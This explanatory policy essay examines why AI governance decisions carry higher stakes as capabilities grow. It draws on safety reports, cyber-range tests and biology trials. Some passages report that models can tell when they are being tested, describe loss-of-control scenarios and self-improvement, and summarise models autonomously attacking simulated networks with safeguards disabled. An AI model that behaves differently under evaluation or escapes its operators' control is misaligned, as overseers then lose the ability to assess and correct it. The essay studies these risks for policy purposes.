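# Rising Stakes of AI Governance Decisions as Capabilities Grow, and How Policymakers Weigh Them

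## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI governance means deciding how people may develop, release, trade, use and oversee artificial intelligence. Companies make many of these decisions through their own policies, and governments make the rest through laws, export controls, public funding and testing institutes, and sometimes by doing nothing. Many discussions of the government's role now include the argument that as AI systems become more capable, a government's choices about them can do more good or more harm, and that governments often have to make these choices before the evidence is available.

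That sentence combines three claims, and a person can accept one without the others. The first is that AI capability is growing, which can be tested by measurement. The second is that this growth makes government decisions matter more. This doesn't follow automatically, because a model might get far better at pure mathematics without changing much that a government could help or hinder. The third is that governments need to act soon. Someone could accept the first two claims and still think governments can wait, because the harms will be small and slow to arrive at first. The argument as a whole doesn't favour regulation, since a government that blocks a useful system too soon has also made an important decision badly.

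### The terms

Capability means what a system can do when someone uses it well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, also includes how competently the system does it and under what conditions. A system has a capability even when nobody is using it, but whether it endangers anyone depends on who uses it and where. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, makes a similar point by distinguishing the safety of a knife from the safety of a knife on a playground. Capability also differs from power, which requires access and resources as well.

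A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the set changes quickly. Bommasani and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models from the same companies have since overtaken all three.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Like a driver who knows the examiner is in the car, a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous capability before release.

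Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An icy doorstep is a modest risk to a teenager but a serious one to an 80-year-old, who is more likely to fall and more likely to break a hip. Marginal risk is the risk that something new adds to what already exists. A shop that starts stocking a fifth brand of kitchen knife adds almost nothing to the risk of stabbings in its town.

Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk and ask whether AI models pose dangers beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. That seems right, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk against existing models as well as other technologies. If each new model is compared only with the last one, ten increases in risk can each look negligible while adding up to a large increase over the risk from search engines.

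A governance decision is a choice by a public authority about how people develop, release, trade, use or oversee AI, including the choice to do nothing. Similarly, a town council that leaves a dangerous junction off its agenda has decided to keep the junction as it is. The stakes of a decision are the difference in outcome between choosing well and choosing badly.

### Why stakes and risk can part ways

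High stakes and high risk are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether hospitals may use an AI system that reads scans. The first version prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 10 by missing tumours. Allowing it would save 90 more lives a year than banning it, so the stakes are 90 lives a year. Two years later, a better version prevents 1,000 deaths a year and also causes 10. The risk is still 10 deaths a year, but the stakes have risen to 990 lives, entirely because a ban would now forgo greater benefits.

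Let B be the expected benefit of allowing the system and H the expected harm. If the only options are to allow or forbid it, the stakes are the absolute value of B − H, while the risk is H alone. A ministry that tracked only H would see no reason to revisit its decision if only B changed.

The stakes also depend on which options are available, because they are the gap between the best available option and the worst. A version of the system might prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 1,000. If the only options are to allow it or forbid it, both lead to the same number of deaths and nothing is at stake, although the risk is a hundred times what it was. A third option is to let hospitals use the system if a radiologist checks its readings. The check halves the deaths it causes, to 500, and slows the work enough that it prevents only 900. This option saves 400 lives on balance, so 400 lives are at stake,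 which a ministry that considered only banning or permitting the system would miss.

Real cases are messier than this because the people a system helps are usually not the people it hurts, and officials can't see the benefits and harms equally well. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technologies, benefits tend to be immediate, concrete and easy to assign to someone, while harms tend to come late and fall on everyone a little, so harms are easy to undercount in advance. With a ban, the lost benefits are easy to miss, since nobody can identify the patient whom a forbidden system would have saved.

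The *International AI Safety Report* focuses on risk by design. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge significant benefits in healthcare, research and education, but a full account of the stakes would have to assess them as well.

### Where the argument comes from

The part about timing is much older than the current AI debate. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge published *The Social Control of Technology*, the source of the Collingridge dilemma. The short form in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

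Croy (1996) lays out the reasoning in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them and be able to change the technology. They lack the knowledge early on and the ability later. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but changing the car means also changing the many technologies that have grown up around it.

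Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was futile. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

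Croy makes the good objection that the remedy needs some of the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring it either. Croy thinks prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car, and for most technologies, what people can foresee falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late.

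The record of environmental and safety regulation mostly supports this middle position. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of it and treats the dilemma as real but far less crippling than its starkest wording implies. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or when operators had built precaution into the whole system, as in civil aviation. They struggled when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, when the harm depended on how people reacted to the technology, or when the technology was too diffuse to define. The article puts artificial intelligence in that last group. This classification may be too pessimistic for parts of the problem, since the article predates today's general-purpose models and some AI risks arise through mechanisms that authorities already understand, such as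 software vulnerabilities. Even where regulators succeeded, they often arrived late, which was tolerable only because nothing had collapsed beyond repair in the meantime.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, world leaders called for an evidence base to inform critical decisions about general-purpose AI. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it gave the timing problem a new name, the "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed.

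The California study went a step further and argued that evidence-based policy need not wait for observed harm. It followed a request from Governor Gavin Newsom, who asked three academic leaders for advice on suitable guardrails in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. In the report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues accept prediction as evidence if it rests on technical methods, simulation or careful comparison with past cases. They note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

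The histories of computer security and climate change show that ignoring predictions can do harm. Researchers had warned about weak computer security well before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all machines on the internet within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses largely in place. Bommasani and colleagues put the accuracy of global warming projections by ExxonMobil's researchers at 63 to 83 per cent, yet the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

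The nuclear example makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because physicists understand explosions very well, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. The early warnings also came true in all three of their main histories (internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels). By contrast, *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how some experts feared catastrophe from the first recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and later from new particle colliders. The research went ahead after expert review and no catastrophe followed, although the article says this may have been luck.

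So prediction can count as evidence, but how much weight a given prediction deserves is a separate question. Bommasani and colleagues seem aware of this, since they write that the costs of inaction are extremely high if the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, and that they are uncertain whether those people are. California has since passed a law that includes an incident-reporting channel and whistleblower protections (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), both of which the study had discussed.

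### How fast capability is growing

Two measures give a rough idea of the pace. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put that length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it cannot measure reliably beyond that point with its current tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score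 rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*) to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). The points have no everyday meaning, so the index is useful mainly for comparing models and rates of progress. Published assessments date quickly at this pace. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Neither METR's measure nor Epoch's measures harm, which also depends on who is using a model, for what purpose, and whether the people defending against them have it too.

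## How greater capability raises the stakes of a government's choice

Several steps lie between an AI system's test score and a cured patient or a bankrupt firm, and the effect of a capability gain can grow, shrink or disappear at any of them.

### From capability to consequence

The stakes begin to rise when a system can do something new, or do a task more reliably. On its own this changes little outside the laboratory. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns against confusing capability with productivity or welfare. The same capability can support a doctor's judgement or automate more work without a lasting gain in productivity.

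Next, the capability spreads to more people. Only a few rich developers have it at first, but developers with less computing power catch up as chips and algorithms improve, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adds that regulators find this kind of spread harder to see and police. Widespread access to a capability poses a different problem from its use by a few experts, even if the widely available version is weaker.

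The system may also act with less supervision, as when an AI agent carries out a task of many steps without a person approving each one. If a clerk reads a weekly summary of payments instead of approving each one, an error can be repeated all week before the clerk sees it. Less supervision also lets one person run many tasks at once, such as processing insurance claims or carrying out scams.

The harm a mistake or an attack can do depends on what the system is connected to. A wrong answer in a chat window wastes a few hours of someone's time, but the same error in software that runs a power grid could spread to everything that needs electricity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore recommends checking for failures that could cascade across connected systems, and forgoing some deployments altogether. User numbers are a poor guide to this exposure. Bengio and colleagues count at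 least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, but most of them could be using the systems for low-stakes tasks such as finding recipes.

Meanwhile, defenders respond, often with the same tools. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find its flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. When internet worms arrived earlier, however, 15-year-olds could for a while bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage.

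### The arithmetic of misuse

For deliberate misuse, a simple product captures most of this chain:

Expected harm = number who try × chance of success × share not stopped by defences × damage per success

The chance of success here means the chance that an attempt would work if no defence stopped it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to use AI to defraud companies, and that their chance of success is 1%. Defences stop half of the ten attempts that would otherwise work, and each of the five remaining frauds costs $10 million, so the total harm is $50 million a year.

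Then a better model raises the chance of success to 5 per cent, while companies improve their defences enough to stop 80 per cent of competent attempts. The 50 competent attempts now lead to ten successful frauds and $100 million of harm, so harm has only doubled after a fivefold gain in capability.

| Invented case, with 1,000 attempts and $10 million per success | Chance of success | Stopped by defences | Expected harm |
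|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old defences | 1% | 50% | $50 million |
| Old model, better defences | 1% | 80% | $20 million |
| New model, old defences | 5% | 50% | $250 million |
| New model, better defences | 5% | 80% | $100 million |

The risk has doubled, but the stakes of a government's decision can rise by more. Suppose the government is deciding whether to pay for the better defences, which would save $30 million a year with the old model and $150 million with the new one. Before counting the cost of the defences, the stakes of that decision have risen fivefold. If the defences cost $60 million a year, they would cost more than they save with the old model but much less than they save with the new one.

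To keep harm at its original $50 million, defences would have to stop 90 per cent of attempts. Whenever the chance of success rises by some factor, the share that gets through has to fall by the same factor to keep harm constant. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent may be feasible, but after another fivefold gain the defences would have to stop 98 per cent. If defenders instead gained more from the new model than the fraudsters did and stopped 95 per cent of attempts, harm would fall to $25 million, half of what it was before the model existed.

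The four terms also affect one another. When a crime is more likely to succeed, more people will probably try it. If 3,000 people tried instead of 1,000, the last row of the table would read $300 million. Averages can also mislead, since ten frauds of $10 million and one of $100 million have the same total but require different preparations.

### Harms the formula has no term for

In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. This can happen without anyone trying to do harm, so "number who try" has no clear meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes between a system's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do in real use), and the setting in which people deploy it. A government could therefore lower the risk without changing systems' capabilities, by keeping them out of settings where a failure would spread.

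*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the control problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t and C_control(t) is the capacity to control them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The two quantities have no common unit, so the formula can help organise questions but can't be calculated. The paper says that a widening gap does not establish that catastrophe will follow, and it gives neither a safety threshold nor a probability. It adds that even quite limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or use them for important decisions.

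Loss of control would also undermine the defence term in the misuse formula, which assumes that the defenders' AI acts in their interest. The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no defence if the attacker's and the defender's systems both pursue goals of their own. That possibility is much more speculative than fraud, but governments don't need to believe in it to worry about AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of talk about AI doom, accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

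Power can also become concentrated legally. If one company's model could do the work of a thousand analysts six months before any rival's, the company might use that lead to outbid its rivals in every market it entered, and defences against attacks would not stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting who may have powerful models would strengthen a few large firms. The AI Futures Project replies that real proposals mostly regulate corporations or bind countries by treaty, and would reduce concentration. Both could be right about different rules, since a licence that only large firms can afford protects those firms, while a limit that applies only to the largest models does not. A government that licenses models also gains power, and might keep it after the original danger has passed.

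Finally, the formula describes a single year, but a choice made this year can narrow later choices, especially if it is hard to undo. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against relying on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models scarce. If a government does this and neglects its defences, one advance that makes models cheaper to train could undo the policy. In the invented example, that country would face the new model with its old defences and lose $250 million a year instead of $100 million. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is more favourable to controls on computing power, but it describes a similar view, that society must use the time gained from such controls to prepare for the spread of advanced AI.

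### Why a wrong restriction costs more too

The same multiplication applies to good uses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 research teams a year use AI to look for new treatments. One team in a hundred finds one, half of those treatments are approved and reach patients, and each that does is worth $10 million. The benefit is $50 million a year. If a better model raises the success rate to five in a hundred, the benefit rises to $250 million. A rule that kept half of the teams from using AI would forgo $25 million a year with the old model and $125 million with the new one.

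If the rule applied to everybody and halved fraud attempts as well, then with the old model and old defences it would prevent $25 million of fraud and forgo $25 million of treatments, breaking even. With the new model and better defences, it would prevent $50 million of fraud and forgo $125 million of treatments, a net loss of $75 million a year. With the new model and old defences, both figures would be $125 million, and the rule would break even again. In this example, better models make the restriction a mistake only if defences improve too.

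Fraudsters are also less likely than research teams to obey a rule. A blanket rule might stop half of the researchers but only a tenth of the criminals, which would make it much worse than the example suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan argue similarly in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that limits on what companies may release burden a tool's makers and honest users in order to stop a small number of others. A narrow rule, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could instead stop a larger share of malicious users than of honest ones.

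Encryption is a historical example. The US government once imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to access private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications from the police, which was reasonable, since criminals do. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But officials in the early 1990s would have had trouble estimating the value of an online economy that barely existed.

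Greater capability doesn't automatically bring benefits either. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competition can cancel out the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write three times as many pages, the judge has more to read and the verdict may be no better. So it is as much a mistake to forecast that public benefit will rise in proportion to capability as to forecast that harm will.

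### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide restates the thesis of their 2025 essay, also called AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow to arrive, even if capabilities keep advancing fast. If they are right, governments may have much more time than the growth in capability suggests.

They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than on intelligence as such. That seems right but incomplete. A brilliant person in prison is still confined, but people give access to those who are useful to them, and a capable AI system is useful. The AI Futures Project expects governments and armed forces to be among the earliest important adopters, which would give AI systems a good deal of access at once.

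They also argue that technologies spread slowly. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages. A language model is a new capability, a code editor built on it is a product, people making simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and adaptation comes when whole ways of working change. Each stage has its own delays. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because losing games harmed no one, whereas developers of driverless cars went through a similar loop of practice and improvement for more than two decades because errors on the road kill people.

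Each camp cites adoption figures that support its view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about the same time in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The sixfold difference presumably arises because different doctors answered different questions, so neither figure can settle how fast AI is spreading. All of these figures are also at least a year old.

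Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from AI's slow diffusion that control belongs mainly at deployment, when people put a system to use. They argue that benefits and risks arise there, and that hospitals, courts, employers and regulators all have a say in deployment. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and to worry less about the speed of research.

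In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, however, Kapoor and Narayanan state that their argument has an exception for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which an organisation adopts a tool. A hospital needs a budget, a contract, staff training and a lawyer's opinion before it uses a new model, while a fraudster needs only an account. Slow diffusion therefore delays many of the benefits without delaying misuse much, and the years before those benefits arrive could be the worst. This makes early spending on defences, which Kapoor and Narayanan already recommend, more urgent.

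### Whether AI could shorten the delay

The economic half of their case depends on whether future AI systems would face the same delays as past technologies, a question that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the diffusion crux. One view is that approval procedures, liability, infrastructure and the reorganisation of firms would slow adoption however capable the systems were, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. Another is that a sufficiently capable system might learn on the job and overcome obstacles to its own adoption. An agent that could study a firm's old software, write the missing connections and train the staff would remove some of the work that makes adoption slow, though it still couldn't take on legal liability.

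In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra identify the disagreement more precisely. Narayanan thinks AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations, and that this sets the pace of AI progress. Cotra asks what happens if systems get better at applying what they learned where data is plentiful to new tasks. A travel-booking agent might then need far less practice with real bookings. Whether this happens is at least partly testable, because firms can measure how much practice each generation of models needs on a new task.

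The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the most important of these are the AI companies themselves. They face little regulation, know how to use the technology and can use each model to build the next. This is the route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. If the first important use of a model is inside the company that built it, control at deployment has to start there, and rules for its use in hospitals and courts would come too late.

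Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the time a drug trial takes. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But in a footnote to their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they grant that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Their point about outside obstacles seems strong for medicine but weak for software, where a company can test a change in minutes. Automated research could therefore speed up AI's adoption in cyberattack and cyberdefence long before it did so in health care, and a single estimate of how fast AI diffuses would be wrong for both.

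The two camps are closer on policy than on forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents about 75 per cent allies and says both camps recommend transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation. Many existing laws are also outside the dispute. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes.

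### The disagreement at Brookings

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gathered scholars from across its programmes for *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), a discussion of the risks of AI and how regulation might prevent them. The title combines two questions that need separate answers. Someone who thinks the threat is real but that no regulation could prevent it should see little at stake in a regulatory decision, however high the risk. Also that month, in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed whether existential fears overshadow immediate threats.

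Brookings publications differ in their priorities for AI governance. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) supported, for the time being, policymakers' move away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, because limited resources should go mostly to more urgent risks. It added that policymakers still needed to understand the existential threat. By contrast, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would have risk-reduction standards cover only three areas: loss of control, cybersecurity and biological risks. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, focuses on who decides and on ensuring that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

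The proposal for Congress would at first limit regulation to risks that people can clearly articulate and measure, and loss of control fits that test badly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* compares two companies' 2025 thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's required a model to be able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's required AI to have already accelerated progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The first threshold concerns what a model can do and the second what has already happened, so a model could cross either without crossing the other. If the law relied on measurement, Congress would have to choose between them or find something better. The 2025 argument about urgency is reasonable while officials' time is the scarce resource, but it gets weaker if preparing for loss of control takes years and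 the warning comes late.

### When the argument holds and when it fails

Greater capability raises the stakes only if it eases a step that was holding people back. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppose, with invented figures, that one plotter in ten can get the materials and one in twenty of those has the equipment and skill. If AI raises the share who can find the information from 20 to 100 per cent, a plotter's chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If 90 per cent could already find it, the chance rises only from 0.45 to 0.5 per cent. A model that could coach someone through laboratory work would help with practical skill instead, and might matter even where information was already easy to find.

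The stakes also depend on whether the government has an option that changes the outcome. If a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model within three months, a national ban on releasing the first one delays access by three months at most, however dangerous the model is. The delay may be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their systems. If they don't, the ban achieves very little, while the decision about funding defences matters more with every new model. An agreement between the countries concerned could raise the stakes of the release decision again.

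The argument mostly fails where private defences adjust by themselves. Banks bear much of the cost of fraud, so they might have raised their defences from 50 to 80 per cent without public money, in which case the government's programme would have added nothing. But Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists schools, small public agencies and many hospitals among the under-defended, and a school that can't afford a security specialist still can't afford one when attackers improve.

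Even where the stakes rise, some decisions can wait. If hospitals need five years to adopt a new diagnostic system, a health ministry can run trials before it sets the rules for general use. A ministry that fights fraud has less time, because fraudsters can start using a new model as soon as it is released.

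## What tests and incidents show about capability and harm

Governments learn what AI systems can do from test scores and what has gone wrong so far from incident records. Test scores and recorded incidents don't always rise and fall together. Cybersecurity has the fullest record, because the British government has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and also counts the attacks that organisations report to it.

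### Cyberattacks in simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

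The Last Ones was easy in some important ways, since the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. On such networks, though, a success rate of 3 in 10 is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, five give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker can do this on a network that nobody watches, but on a defended one the first failure might reveal the attack.

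AISI, like METR, tracks the length of task that a model can complete, but it uses hacking tasks and a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a new trend.

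The direction looks solid, but the exact doubling time looks uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can barely measure further improvement. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do. However, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

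Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects that time-horizon results look impressive only because researchers accept so many failures. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, thezvi quotes this objection beside METR's figures for an early Mythos Preview. The model's horizon of at least 16 hours falls to under 4 hours when the required success rate is 80 per cent, and to under 5 minutes when it is 99 per cent. Unreliability may hold back good uses more than bad ones, because a hospital or a bank can't use a system that fails one time in five on serious work, while an attacker can still profit if one attempt in ten succeeds.

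On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way to break it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

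Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the caveats to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Because of that error, the test provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The error does make the comparison with The Last Ones fairer, because the attacker started inside the network there too.

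Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. The simulated network may well be more secure than many real ones.

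### Attacks on real organisations

For the first half of 2026, sceptics could point to how little harm had occurred. Epoch AI reports that they argued the launch of GPT-5.5 led to no cyber catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

In November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

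This suggests that AI has so far mostly raised the number of attempts, the first term in the misuse formula, rather than each attempt's chance of success. If so, the abilities that AISI's hardest ranges measure have not yet contributed much to the harm. That could change soon. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months.

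The most prominent case is an attack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that some online services were down for more than 48 hours and that the department brought in 600 extra helpline staff. Regular payments continued, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled, citing the speed and nature of the activity. Speed is weak evidence by itself, since the Morris worm spread across the internet within a day in 1988 without any AI. The government had not named the attackers' tools and was still investigating.

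National figures don't yet show the effect of the rise in AI-assisted attacks, because the year they cover ended just before it began. In that year, which ran to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

Defenders have gained from the same models. A British government pilot used frontier AI to look for flaws in government code and found hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, reports that companies with early access to Mythos Preview found many thousands of vulnerabilities they estimated to be serious. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so these counts reflect how much work defenders now have as well as how much they have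 gained.

### Biology

Models have done well on written biology tests for some time. Biology PhD holders average 40 to 50 per cent on a private set of questions that AISI uses. A model first beat that average in 2024, and frontier models have since scored far higher, though the questions measure only knowledge.

Some of AISI's studies come closer to practical work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as with only the internet. How worrying that is depends on the starting rate, since five times 1 per cent is only 5 per cent, while five times 15 per cent is 75 per cent. Someone with a good protocol may also fail to carry it out.

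In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people succeed in the laboratory. They assigned 153 novices to work with or without mid-2025 AI models. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most, because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't.

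But the percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people and five among 76, so a single person may account for the whole difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. If AI had raised the rate to 30 per cent, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn even a third of novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help.

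The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. In the Zero Energy tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every completed run, so a null result can quickly become outdated. Progress in biology might be slower if the main obstacle is manual skill, which a person has to practise, but it could also come suddenly if a model gets good enough at watching an experiment and working out why it failed. Governments would learn more from a repeat of the trial with current models than from any extrapolation from the old one.

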